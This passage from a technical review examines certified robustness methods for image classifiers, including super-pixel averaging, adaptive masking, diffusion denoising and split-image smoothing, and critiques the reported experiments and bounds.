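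Part of that length is harmless. Averaging leaves an image of uniform colour unchanged, whatever the groups, so we can subtract the image's mean colour from x before measuring its length. A mid-grey image then has length zero. If the pixel values typically deviate from the mean colour by 0.2, the length for a CIFAR-10 image is about 11. With R = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the bounds compare as follows:

| Bound | Length used for x | Certified radius |
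|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2 as stated, (1 − ρ)R | none | 0.90 |
| Appendix, R/(1 + 3ρ) | at most 1 | 0.77 |
| Direct bound | 1 | 0.91 |
| Direct bound | 27.7 | 0.27 |
| Direct bound, mean colour subtracted | 11.1 | 0.47 |

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* gives a more general requirement that includes the direct bound as a special case. If a system transforms the image before adding noise, a certificate for the original image needs a proven limit on how far the transformed image can move when the original changes. But averaging before adding noise loses the noise reduction. If the program instead finds the groups once and applies them after adding noise, the three-pixel example rules out any similar bound.

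### Soft membership

A natural repair is to let a pixel belong partly to several groups, so that it moves gradually from one to another as the image changes. Jampani and colleagues developed such a version of SLIC in order to train it together with a neural network. The weight of pixel p in group i is

exp(−‖I_p − S_i‖²),

where I_p holds the position and colour of the pixel and S_i holds those of the group's centre. Each centre is a weighted average of the pixels. To return to an image, the method gives each pixel a weighted average of the groups' values. Jampani and colleagues limited each pixel to the nine surrounding groups to save memory, and they saw no loss in segmentation quality from replacing hard membership with soft.

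Soft weights change continuously with the image, so the finite-partition argument no longer applies, but ρ can still be large. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and two centres have values 0.5 apart, the share of a pixel between them in either group changes by at most 0.25 per unit of pixel value, ignoring position and any movement of the centres. But these weights hardly separate the groups, since a pixel at one centre belongs 56% to that group and 44% to the other. Multiplying the values by ten before computing the weights makes the separation almost perfect at the centres but raises the maximum rate of change a hundredfold, to 25.

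Soft averaging is also no longer a projection, since applying it a second time can change the image again. Take three pixels with values (0, 0.5, 1), where the first belongs wholly to one group, the last wholly to another, and the middle one half to each. The group means are 0.17 and 0.83, so the averaged image is (0.17, 0.5, 0.83). A second round gives (0.28, 0.5, 0.72). Averaging over hard groups a second time changes nothing, and the proofs by Goli and Farnia use this property. The direct bound does not need it, provided that each pixel's weights add up to 1 before the program computes the group means.

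Segmenting the received image once and averaging after adding noise is still unsafe with soft membership, even when ρ is small. In the example, the middle value of every averaged copy lies exactly halfway between the other two. If a tiny perturbation changes the middle pixel's weights from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.51 and 0.49, the middle value is no longer halfway in any copy. A base classifier that checks whether it is halfway would switch from a unanimous vote for one label to a unanimous vote for another. Ruling this out requires a limit on how much the base classifier's output can change when its input changes slightly, and the vote share does not provide one.

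If the program recomputes the soft weights on each noisy copy, the standard certificate holds for any ρ. Any benefit would then come from a higher p_A. Research on image denoising gives some support for this. In *Soft Superpixel Neighborhood Attention*, Gauen and Chan (2024) studied network layers that denoise each pixel using information from its neighbours. They found that using hard super-pixels could do worse than ignoring super-pixels, while a layer that used membership probabilities outperformed the alternatives they tested.

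In the code repository for the paper *Soft Super-Pixel Partitioning for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, the developer hgoli02 describes a soft version of PPRS that "stabilizes boundary pixels" and credits it with better certified robustness.

### Using a separate noisy look to choose the groups

The multi-look theorem of Lyu and colleagues gives another valid way to adapt the groups to the image. For each vote, the program would choose the groups from one noisy copy of the image, or look, with noise level σ₁. It would then take a second look with fresh noise at level σ₂, average within those groups and classify the result. The two looks together are equivalent to a single look at level σ, where 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂², so a certificate at σ = 0.5 with σ₁ = 1 requires σ₂ ≈ 0.58. An attacker can still influence the groups, but only through the first look, which the formula already includes.

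The reason is the density ratio from the original proof, which measures how well an observation distinguishes x from x + δ. For one look, the logarithm of this ratio is Gaussian with variance ‖δ‖₂²/σ². For two looks, the logarithms add. Given the first look, the second logarithm has variance ‖δ‖₂²/σ₂² whatever groups the program has chosen, so the total variance is the same as for a single look at level σ.

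If both looks cover the whole image, we can produce them from one noisy copy. Let z be a copy with σ = 0.5, and let w be extra Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.87. Then z + w and z − w/3 are two independent looks with noise levels 1.0 and 0.58. Choosing groups on the first and averaging the second is therefore a randomized way of segmenting each copy, which the standard theorem already covers. The groups do not depend on the noise being averaged, so averaging over a group of 16 pixels reduces that noise from 0.58 to 0.14, close to the 0.125 that a fixed group would give at σ = 0.5. However, the program has to find the groups at the higher noise level, σ = 1.0.

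### Masks instead of groups

Lyu and colleagues used the first look to choose a mask instead of groups. Their method, Adaptive Randomized Smoothing, has these steps:

1. Add noise to the image and let a network predict a weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel.
2. Multiply the received image by these weights and add fresh noise.
3. Combine the two noisy images, giving more weight to the less noisy one at each pixel.
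4. Classify the combined image.

The method is designed for attackers who can change each pixel value by at most r, which is an ℓ∞ limit. Such changes can reach an ℓ2 norm of r√d. Multiplying by a mask w limits the norm to r‖w‖₂, so the second look can use less noise for the same guarantee. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels and removes the rest, the noise level in the second look falls by half, including on the pixels it keeps.

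The improvements were largest in tests with many irrelevant pixels. In one, Lyu and colleagues placed CIFAR-10 images on larger background photographs. In another, the classifier decided whether the mouth was slightly open in celebrity photographs from CelebA. The table gives accuracy at radius 0 and certified accuracy at the other radii.

| Test | σ | ℓ∞ radius | Standard smoothing | With mask |
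|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no background | 0.5 | 0 | 63.6% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10 on 96×96 background | 0.5 | 0 | 56.6% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-10 on 96×96 background | 1.0 | 0 | 33.8% | 56.3% |
| CelebA | 0.5 | 0 | 91.0% | 94.3% |
| CelebA | 0.5 | 0.004 | 45.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.001 | 48.9% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.005 | 21.7% | 23.1% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 200 test images. Without a background, using one fixed mask for all images gave 64.8%, slightly better than the adaptive mask. On ImageNet, where Lyu and colleagues added nothing for the mask to remove, the gains were below two percentage points. The radius of 0.001 there allows each pixel value to change by about a quarter of the gap between adjacent stored values.

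These gains do not carry over to the ℓ2 radius. Lyu and colleagues point out that an attacker with an ℓ2 limit can put the whole perturbation on pixels that the mask keeps. The mask then does not shorten the perturbation, so the second look needs as much noise as before. But averaging within groups can still increase the ℓ2 radius by raising p_A.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to many looks and an ℓ2 certificate. The method uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise, to turn pure noise into an image over 20 steps. Each step mixes the network's current guess with a little of the received image and then adds fresh noise. The noise levels may depend on earlier steps, as long as a running total stays within a limit set in advance. Each step adds to this total the squared ratio of the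 weight given to the received image to the noise level. Once a pixel reaches the limit, the method stops using the received image for that pixel.

On 250 ImageNet images, they compared the method with DensePure, which also removes noise with a diffusion model over several steps but doesn't look at the received image again. Both methods classified five cleaned versions for each vote. The shares of images with a correct, certified label were:

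| σ | DensePure | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 61.6% | 60.4% |
| 1.5 | 45.6% | 46.8% |
| 2.0 | 31.2% | 32.0% |

The differences amount to two or three images in each row. The pseudocode also sets the limit to 1/σ, although the proof requires 1/σ². The two are equal at σ = 1.0, but at 1.5 and 2.0 the pseudocode takes more information from the image than the certificate allows. If the experiments used the pseudocode's limit, the true noise levels in those rows were as low as 1.22 and 1.41, which may explain the adaptive method's small advantage.

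## What did the super-pixel experiments find?

If the program segments every noisy copy, the certificate is valid even when the segmentation is poor, and whether super-pixels enlarge the radius depends on how much they raise p_A. Goli and Farnia tested three super-pixel algorithms on four image datasets, and all twelve combinations gave certified accuracy 6 to 20 percentage points higher than ordinary smoothing. But their classifiers had probably never trained on noisy images, and the main results table omits both the noise level and the radius.

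### Three ways to form super-pixels

SLIC, which Goli and Farnia used for most of their tests, builds groups around centres that start on a grid. Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011), in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, let the user choose the number of groups, k. In an image with N pixels, the centres start S = √(N/k) pixels apart, and the program compares each centre only with pixels in a 2S×2S square around it. The distance between a pixel and a centre is

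D = √( d_c² + m²(d_s/S)² ),

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance within the image and m is the weight of position, 10 by default. Ten rounds are enough for most images. A final step then moves stray pixels, which have no connection to the rest of their group, into a nearby group. *FuSS* (2022) points out that SLIC's very even groups may neglect the natural edges of an image.

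Felzenszwalb's method treats the image as a network of links between neighbouring pixels, each weighted by the difference between its two pixels. Every pixel starts as its own group, and the program goes through the links from lightest to heaviest. It merges the two groups a link joins if the link's weight is not much larger than the differences already inside each group. The limit is looser for small groups. The groups are very irregular in size and shape, but they follow edges well. On clean photographs with about 500 groups each, Achanta and colleagues found that 84% of the edges people had marked lay within two pixels of a group boundary, compared with 82% for SLIC and 79% for Quickshift.

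Quickshift represents each pixel by its position and colour, and estimates the density of pixels around it in this space. It then links each pixel to the nearest one with a higher density. These links form a tree, and cutting the links longer than a chosen length splits the tree into super-pixels.

Only SLIC lets the user set the number of groups directly. With the other two algorithms, the number depends on the image and therefore also on the noise.

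### How noise disturbs the groups

Smoothing adds far more noise than super-pixel algorithms usually handle. *Superpixel Segmentation* (2024), a review of the field, describes Gaussian noise with a variance of 20 as strong. On the 0-to-255 pixel scale, that is a standard deviation of 4.5 steps, or σ = 0.018. Even if 20 were the standard deviation rather than the variance, σ would be only 0.08. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 128 steps.

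For SLIC, Achanta and colleagues measure colour in CIELAB, where lightness runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. Noise at σ = 0.5 typically shifts the lightness of a mid-grey pixel by about 50. With the default m = 10, the position term in D is at most 14, so the noise largely determines which nearby centre a pixel joins, and averaging then removes less of that noise. Even at m = 40, the highest value they suggest, the position term is at most 57. Goli and Farnia do not give their value of m.

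Noise hampers Felzenszwalb's method by making two neighbouring pixels in an area of uniform colour typically differ by σ√2, or 0.71. Few real edges are that strong, so they hardly stand out unless the program blurs the image first. Noise hampers Quickshift by spreading apart the colours of pixels that used to be nearly the same.

Published results conflict on how well super-pixels hold up under milder noise. *Power-SLIC* (Fiedler and Alpers, 2020) cites several earlier studies in which performance degraded severely as the noise increased. But in *Superpixels* (2016), a large comparison of algorithms, turning up to 16% of pixels black or white only slightly reduced the quality of most segmentations, and results with Gaussian noise were similar. Quickshift compensated by producing more groups. In the black-and-white test, however, at least 84% of the pixels kept their original values, whereas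 smoothing disturbs all of them.

*Superpixel Segmentation* reports that filtering noisy images before segmenting them prevented dramatic losses of accuracy for all the methods tested. It used a bilateral filter, which averages nearby pixels of similar value. The smoothing theorem allows such a filter if it uses only the noisy copy of the image. Some segmentation algorithms are also built to resist noise. In the tests of *Fuzzy SLIC* (2018), SCALP did best under Gaussian noise and Fuzzy SLIC came second. Goli and Farnia describe no filtering step and tested neither of these algorithms, so better pixel groups may be possible.

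### Higher certified accuracy on all four datasets

Goli and Farnia ran their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. The base classifiers were standard pre-trained ResNet-18 networks. To save computation, they tested on only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. SLIC divided each CIFAR-10 image into about 250 super-pixels and each ImageNet image into about 1,000.

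They report these certified accuracies:

| Dataset | Ordinary smoothing | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.1% | 51.9% | 53.0% | 55.0% | 19.9 |
| ImageNet, ten labels | 58.5% | 68.7% | 72.2% | 64.3% | 13.7 |
| MNIST | 79.6% | 94.9% | 98.2% | 97.7% | 18.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.2% | 80.0% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 10.0 |

The paper does not give the number of test images, but the largest gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Even with 100 images, the gain on CIFAR-10 would be almost three standard errors. If we treat the two results as independent, it would take roughly 1,200 images for the smallest gain, 5.8 points for Felzenszwalb's method on ImageNet, to be equally convincing.

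The relative improvement was largest on MNIST, where the share of images without a correct certificate fell by 91%, from 20.4% to 1.8%. It fell by 31% to 37% on the other three datasets. This fits Goli and Farnia's remark that super-pixels seem to work better on images with simple geometry, where clusters of similar pixels are easier to see. A handwritten digit is a light stroke on a dark background, so averaging pixels within either area loses little information.

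They also note that the method needs inputs that a program can divide into meaningful groups, and they expect such grouping to be infeasible for some data, such as genetic data. They suggest that the method could be extended to text and audio, but they tested neither.

The same table lists a "certified F measure", which the paper does not define. The usual F measure combines precision (the share of images given a label that belong to that class) with recall (the share of a class's images that receive the right label). The certified F measure is within four points of certified accuracy in eleven of the twelve super-pixel results. For Felzenszwalb's method on ImageNet, however, it is 77.9%, while certified accuracy is 64.3%. With ten classes of equal size, an F measure that high would require a precision of about 99%, so the figure may be a misprint.

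### The number of groups and the strength of the noise

Goli and Farnia varied the number of SLIC groups and found that PPRS worked badly with very many or very few. With very many, each group shrinks to about a single pixel and PPRS becomes ordinary smoothing, while with very few, the averaged image loses the details that identify the object. The best number differs between datasets, so it has to be tuned. The paper does not mention a separate set of images for tuning, and if they tuned on the same images they used for the final results, the reported gains are somewhat too optimistic.

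The results table has a column headed "Avg Superpixel Size", but its values make much more sense as the number of groups each algorithm produced. For SLIC on CIFAR-10 it lists 231, which is close to the 250 in the text. If 231 were the group size in pixels, a 1,024-pixel CIFAR-10 image would be reduced to only four or five patches of colour. On MNIST, the listed 150 would leave about five patches, yet the certified accuracy there is 94.9%.

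The text has a similar problem with the group size on CIFAR-10. It gives an average of 10.7 pixels per group, but dividing 1,024 pixels into 250 groups gives an average of 4.1. The stated ImageNet average of 50 pixels matches 1,000 groups in a 224×224 image.

If the column does count groups, the number of groups may explain much of the difference between the algorithms. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 72.2% with 925 Quickshift groups, 68.7% with 1,230 SLIC groups and 64.3% with 1,760 Felzenszwalb groups. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, SLIC had the lowest accuracy and 150 groups, about twice as many as the other two algorithms. CIFAR-10 fits this pattern less well, because Quickshift with 340 groups did slightly better than SLIC with 231. Goli and Farnia conclude that the choice of algorithm is flexible. Comparing the algorithms with equal numbers of groups would test this properly.

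The counts also give an estimate of how much averaging could reduce the noise. If an image of N pixels is divided into q fixed groups, averaging within each group leaves noise with a root-mean-square standard deviation of σ√(q/N) over the image. At σ = 0.5, this is 0.20 for Felzenszwalb's method on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for Quickshift on ImageNet. The actual figures are probably higher, because the noise partly determines the groups.

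Goli and Farnia also varied σ. Super-pixels helped more as the noise increased, until the noise reached a level at which accuracy fell sharply. They explain this pattern as a trade-off, because averaging removes noise but also distorts the image, which introduces bias. The distance formula for fixed groups predicts the same pattern. The paper does not give the accuracy on averaged images without noise, which would show directly how much the distortion lowers accuracy.

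Goli and Farnia do not report results for a grid of squares, which would be a useful control. Squares of 2×2 pixels would divide a CIFAR-10 image into 256 groups, and squares of 7×7 pixels would divide an ImageNet image into 1,024, close to the numbers that SLIC produced. Without this comparison, we cannot tell how much of the gain comes from groups that follow the image and how much from averaging neighbouring pixels of any kind. With a grid, the certificate would also cover the whole cylinder described earlier.

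### What radius do these accuracies refer to?

Certified accuracy means little without a radius, and the table gives neither the radius nor σ. Goli and Farnia also plot certified accuracy against the radius at several noise levels, and report that PPRS has higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing at the same σ and radius. A higher curve means that more images reach a given certified radius, but the accuracies in the table cannot be converted into a gain in radius.

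In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used ordinary smoothing, without partitioning, on networks trained on noise. With the best noise level for each radius, they certified 61% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25 and 43% at radius 0.5. The best super-pixel result, 55%, is worse than theirs if it refers to a radius of 0.25 or less, but clearly better if it refers to 0.5 or more. The comparison is only approximate because the networks differ.

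Comparing the methods at the same σ may also favour PPRS. An operator who needs only a small radius can choose weak noise, which harms an ordinary classifier much less. A fair comparison would use the best σ for each method at each radius. PPRS could still perform better, particularly at large radii, which require strong noise.

The number of noisy copies also limits the certified radius. Goli and Farnia report this number only for a set of example images. They certified these images with a 101-layer network at σ = 0.3, using 100 copies to choose the label and 1,000 to estimate the radius. They do not give the failure probability for any of their experiments, but at the usual 0.1%, no radius estimated from 1,000 copies can exceed 2.46σ, or 0.74 here.

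### Were the classifiers trained on noise?

The networks were probably not trained on noisy images. The paper describes them only as "standard pre-trained" and refers to its appendix for details of the set-up, but the appendix doesn't mention any training noise. Standard ResNet-18 networks are trained on clean images, and ordinary smoothing works much worse with them than with networks trained on noisy images.

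The accuracies for ordinary smoothing also suggest this. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained network labelled 57% of images correctly at σ = 0.5, choosing among all 1,000 labels. Goli and Farnia's baseline certified only 58.5%, even though it chose among just ten labels, which is normally much easier. A large radius or very strong noise could also explain the baseline's low figure.

Averaging should most benefit a classifier that has never trained on noise, so the gains in the table may be much smaller for noise-trained networks. Pfrommer and colleagues found a small change in radius with noise-trained networks, which is consistent with this.

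To test whether averaging still helps, we could train two networks with the same architecture and amount of training, one on noisy images and the other on noisy images after averaging, and certify both at several noise levels. The paper doesn't report such an experiment.

### Other methods and later work

The appendix compares PPRS with the framework of Yang and colleagues, which can certify a radius for several kinds of noise. Goli and Farnia tried Gaussian noise and two alternatives, whose densities fall off exponentially or as a power of the noise vector's length. The noise levels were 0.12, 0.2 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for MNIST. These tests compare super-pixels with other kinds of noise, but not with methods that clean the noisy copy before classifying it.

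A learned denoiser is the more natural baseline. Salman and colleagues had put one in front of pre-trained classifiers four years earlier, for the same purpose and with the same guarantee, but Goli and Farnia do not compare PPRS with it. Their results therefore show that removing some noise is better than removing none, not whether super-pixels are a good way to remove it.

Later work has not filled these gaps. Goli and Farnia posted the preprint's only version on 20 September 2024, and its record lists no journal or conference. Goli wrote on a personal website that the two planned to complete some of the proofs and then submit the paper. As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication.

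The main follow-up is Goli's code for soft super-pixels, under the account name hgoli02. Its description repeats the claim that the benefit grows with the noise and gives ImageNet examples at noise levels from 0.2 to 0.5. It also states that PPRS outperforms other methods. A sample command certifies CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.3 with a saved classifier, but the instructions don't explain how to train it. Other researchers could use the code to run the missing comparison with a classifier trained on noisy images.

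## Can the image be split into parts that are smoothed separately?

DRS, the method of Xia and colleagues, divides the pixels between two smaller images, classifies each separately and adds up the votes. It removes no noise, whereas PPRS keeps the whole image and averages away some of the noise. For the same noise level and vote shares, the certified radius of DRS is √2 times the ordinary one, or about 41% larger. But each classifier receives only half the pixels, so the vote shares may fall enough to cancel the gain.

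### Two sub-images, two votes

DRS cuts the image into 2×2 blocks of pixels. One sub-image takes the top-left and bottom-right pixels of every block, and the other takes the remaining two. The split is like separating the black and white squares of a chessboard, so each sub-image still shows the whole scene. A CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values becomes two sub-images with 1,536 values each. The method then has four steps:

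1. Add independent Gaussian noise with the same σ to each sub-image.
2. Enlarge each noisy sub-image to the original size by interpolation, so that networks trained on ordinary images can adapt to it quickly.
3. Classify each one with its own network.
4. Repeat this many times, add the two vote shares of each label, and return the label with the largest total.

The split is the same for every image, so an attacker cannot change it.

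Certification follows the ordinary procedure, with the same numbers of noisy copies, but the program computes a separate lower bound on label A's share of each vote. If the two bounds add up to less than 1, the program abstains. Each bound may be wrong with probability α, so the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 2α, or 0.2% at the usual α of 0.1%. Using α/2 for each bound brings this limit back to 0.1% and lowers the largest possible radius by less than 1%.

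### How an attacker would divide the perturbation

Let p_l and p_r be the probabilities of label A in the two votes. Suppose a perturbation has length s in the first sub-image and t in the second. The sub-images share no pixels, so the perturbation's total length is √(s² + t²).

The half-space bound for ordinary smoothing applies to each vote separately. Label A keeps a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − s/σ) in the first vote and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_r) − t/σ) in the second. The shares of all labels in both votes add up to 2, so A wins if its own two shares add up to more than 1. Because the bell curve is symmetric, Φ(y) + Φ(z) is above 1 exactly when y + z is above 0. Label A is therefore safe as long as

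s + t < σ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) + Φ⁻¹(p_r)).

An attacker with a limited total length wants to make s + t as large as possible. The best choice is s = t, which gives s + t = √2‖δ‖₂, and every other division gives less. The certified radius is therefore

R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p_l) + Φ⁻¹(p_r)).

With σ = 0.5, p_l = 0.95 and p_r = 0.90, the radius is 1.03. At that distance, the worst-case attack adds a perturbation of length 0.73 to each sub-image and lowers the shares to 57% and 43%, which average to 50%, a tie. If both shares equal p, the formula becomes √2σΦ⁻¹(p).

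Xia and colleagues derive the same formula with a longer proof, which also covers a version that includes the runner-up's shares. In one step of the proof, they treat Φ⁻¹ as convex everywhere, although it is concave below one half. The short formula, which they use in their experiments, does not depend on that step.

One of the two shares can be below one half. With p_l = 0.95 and p_r = 0.30, the second network usually predicts another label, but the radius at σ = 0.5 is still 0.40.

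If a perturbation is confined to one sub-image, the guarantee covers lengths up to √2R instead of R. This seldom restricts an attacker, because a change spread evenly over the image, such as a slight brightening, puts the same length into both sub-images, and the guarantee is weakest for that division.

The same argument works if the two sub-images have different noise levels σ_l and σ_r. The condition becomes s/σ_l + t/σ_r < Φ⁻¹(p_l) + Φ⁻¹(p_r), and the radius is

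R = (Φ⁻¹(p_l) + Φ⁻¹(p_r)) / √(1/σ_l² + 1/σ_r²).

Xia and colleagues also consider this case, but they bound the sum of the two lengths, which gives a smaller radius. For noise levels of 0.25 and 0.5 and vote shares of 0.95 in both sub-images, their approach gives a radius of 0.58, compared with 0.74 from the formula above.

### Where the extra 41% comes from

An ordinary base classifier could take the full noisy image, pick one of the two DRS networks with equal probability, and run it on the half of the image that network handles. Its vote share for each label is the average of the two DRS shares, so after smoothing it gives every image the same label as DRS. If the top label's shares are 0.95 and 0.90 and σ = 0.5, the ordinary formula certifies a radius of 0.72, while DRS certifies 1.03.

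DRS can prove more about the same labels because its proof also uses the fact that each network ignores half of the pixels. Without that fact, the proof would have to allow for a single perturbation pushing both votes towards the wrong label at full strength.

Without DRS, an operator would train one network on the full image. DRS gives a larger radius than that network only if the predicted class gets a large enough share of the vote on each half. At the same σ, a 95% share on each half gives the same radius as a 99% share on the full image. Matching a 90% share on the full image takes 82% on each half, and matching 80% takes 72%.

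In the earlier example of k equal pixels with value +a or −a, the loss cancels the gain exactly. Each half contains k/2 pixels, and a network that averages them gives the right label with probability Φ(a√(k/2)/σ). The DRS radius is

(σ/√2) × 2 × a√(k/2)/σ = a√k,

the same as for averaging all k pixels. With 16 pixels, a = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the full average gets 98% of the vote and each half gets 92%, and both methods certify a radius of 1.0.

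The four-pixel classifier, which uses the sign of x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄, gives the same result. If we arrange its pixels in a 2×2 block, the first half computes x₁ − x₄ and the second computes x₃ − x₂. For the example image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), the first half favours label A and the second favours B. The formula gives a radius of 0.05, as before.

Both results follow from a general property of flat boundaries. When there are two labels and both networks have flat boundaries, A wins the combined vote exactly when Φ⁻¹(p_l) + Φ⁻¹(p_r) is positive. Both terms change linearly with the image, so the combined boundary is also flat, and R is the exact distance to it. Ordinary smoothing of a single classifier with that boundary would certify the same distance. DRS can therefore help only when the networks' boundaries are not flat, or when the two networks together use the pixels better than one network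 does.

DRS also resembles pixel averaging. If the method of Goli and Farnia averaged pairs of pixels, it would produce d/2 means with noise σ/√2 and keep the original σ in the radius formula. DRS with noise σ/√2 gives each network d/2 original pixels with the same noise, and for equal vote shares its radius is also σΦ⁻¹(p). The main differences are that DRS collects two votes and does not blur neighbouring pixels together. Averaging over a fixed grid of pixel pairs would therefore be a natural baseline for DRS.

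### Does splitting remove the curse of dimensionality?

Xia and colleagues present DRS as a way to slow the decline of the radius as images get larger. They describe the upper limit on the ordinary radius as falling like 1/√d, where d is the number of pixel values in the image, and the limit for DRS as falling like 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the numbers of pixel values in the two parts. With equal halves, however, m = n = d/2, so the DRS expression equals 2√2/√d, which is larger than 1/√d by a constant factor but falls at the same rate.

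The expression is also a poor guide to how an image should be split, because it gets larger as the split becomes more uneven. If one part were a single pixel value, 1/√m would be 1 for an image of any size, and the decline would seem to have stopped.

The expression leaves out the length of the noise vector. This length grows with the dimension d, which keeps the full bound by Wu and colleagues at about 5σ for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ. The corresponding limit for DRS is about 7.1σ however the pixels are divided, so the ratio is again √2. Both limits decline in the plot by Xia and colleagues only because the plot uses σ = 1/√d.

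Splitting can still make classification easier or harder, and image size may affect this. High-resolution photographs have more redundancy between neighbouring pixels, so a network may lose less accuracy when half the pixels are missing. The bound does not describe this effect, which would depend on the photographs and the network.

### Why not three parts?

If two parts multiply the radius by √2, three might seem to multiply it by √3. The corresponding formula would be

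(σ/√3)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂) + Φ⁻¹(p₃)),

but this is not a valid certificate.

With three parts, A needs a total share of more than 1.5. Suppose its share is p = 0.9993 in each part. An attacker who treats the parts equally has to reduce each share to 0.5. This takes a perturbation of length 3.19σ in each part, or 5.53σ in total, which matches the formula.

The attacker can use a smaller perturbation by leaving the third part unchanged. The attacker then has to reduce the other two shares to about 0.25 each, which takes a length of 3.87σ in each of those parts and 5.47σ in total. A perturbation of length 5.5σ could therefore change the label even though it lies inside the supposed certified radius.

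Lowering a very large vote share even slightly takes a long perturbation. Moving a share from 99.93% to 97.7% takes a length of 1.19σ, while moving it from 50% to 25% takes only 0.67σ. An attacker who leaves one part unchanged avoids the long perturbation needed to start lowering the share in that part. With two parts, this doesn't reduce the overall length, because s + t must reach the same total however the attacker divides it, and an equal division gives the shortest overall length.

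The difference between 5.53σ and 5.47σ is small, and for vote shares below about 99.86% the attack on two parts is no longer smaller than the equal one. But a certificate has to hold in every case, and high vote shares produce the largest radii. Xia and colleagues recognise that the problem is harder with more than two parts. They show that the calculation is no longer convex and offer no certificate for it. A program could search numerically for the smallest attack in each case, but every additional part would also leave each network with fewer pixels.

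### Results with separate halves

Xia and colleagues tested DRS on 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images (every fifth) and 500 ImageNet test images (every hundredth). They used standard networks, with 110 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. These networks had been trained on noisy images, unlike those in the PPRS experiments.

Ordinary smoothing used σ = 0.25 and 0.5. DRS used both levels and also 0.18 and 0.36, which are close to 0.25/√2 and 0.5/√2. At these lower levels, equal vote shares give almost the same radius as ordinary smoothing.

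With plain training on noisy images, DRS raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 42.4% to 50.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.4% to 52.0% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 gain is too large to be due to chance. The ImageNet gain is 18 images, only slightly more than one standard error if we treat the two results as independent. Both methods classified the same images, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller.

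With consistency training, the gains at radius 0.5 were 2.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 on ImageNet. This training penalises a network for giving different answers to different noisy copies of the same image.

The paper describes DRS as better than ordinary smoothing at all radii, but this holds only if one chooses its pair of noise levels after seeing the results. On ImageNet with plain training, the lower pair gave 25.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.5, compared with 28.4% for ordinary smoothing. With consistency training, the higher pair gave 44.6% at radius 0.5, compared with 54.0%.

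#### A stronger baseline

A change in training can raise ordinary smoothing by about as much as DRS did. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on four noisy copies of each image at a time. The following table gives the best certified accuracy at each radius over all the noise levels tested, with plain noise training:

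| Radius | Ordinary smoothing (Xia and colleagues) | DRS | Ordinary smoothing (Sun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.2% | 83.4% | 81.3% |
| 0.25 | 60.5% | 65.8% | 66.7% |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| 0.75 | 33.0% | 35.8% | 34.0% |
| 1.0 | 22.2% | 24.7% | 23.8% |
| 1.25 | 14.9% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| 1.5 | 9.9% | 12.9% | 13.1% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 4.6% | 6.0% |

DRS is ahead at four radii and behind at the other four, and the difference is at most 2.1 points. This makes it hard to attribute the whole gain over the first baseline to the split. Splitting may still help, since DRS networks might improve with the same training.

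DRS also has the advantage of a second network. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary smoothing with several networks that all receive the full image and whose scores are averaged for each noisy copy before a label is chosen. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, ten networks raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 42.2% to 49.8%. Three to five networks gave most of the improvement.

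Splitting may help beyond this effect. When Xia and colleagues used two networks for each half at σ = 0.18, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose further, from 50.2% to 54.6%. The most direct test would compare two networks on separate halves with two networks on the full image, but they do not report this comparison.

#### Average radii

Xia and colleagues also report the average certified radius. They define it as an average over correctly classified images, but their figures fit the usual definition, which averages over all images and counts each error as zero.

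| Dataset and training | Ordinary, σ = 0.25 | DRS, 0.18 | DRS, 0.25 | Ordinary, σ = 0.5 | DRS, 0.36 | DRS, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, plain | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, consistency | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

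If losing half the pixels did not affect the votes, DRS would increase the average radius by 41% at the same σ. The actual increase is 22% to 30% at σ = 0.25 and only 6% to 15% at σ = 0.5. The missing pixels therefore seem to matter more when the noise is strong, which we would expect if the network needs many pixels to average out the noise. When the noise is reduced by a factor of about √2, the increase is between 0% and 16%.

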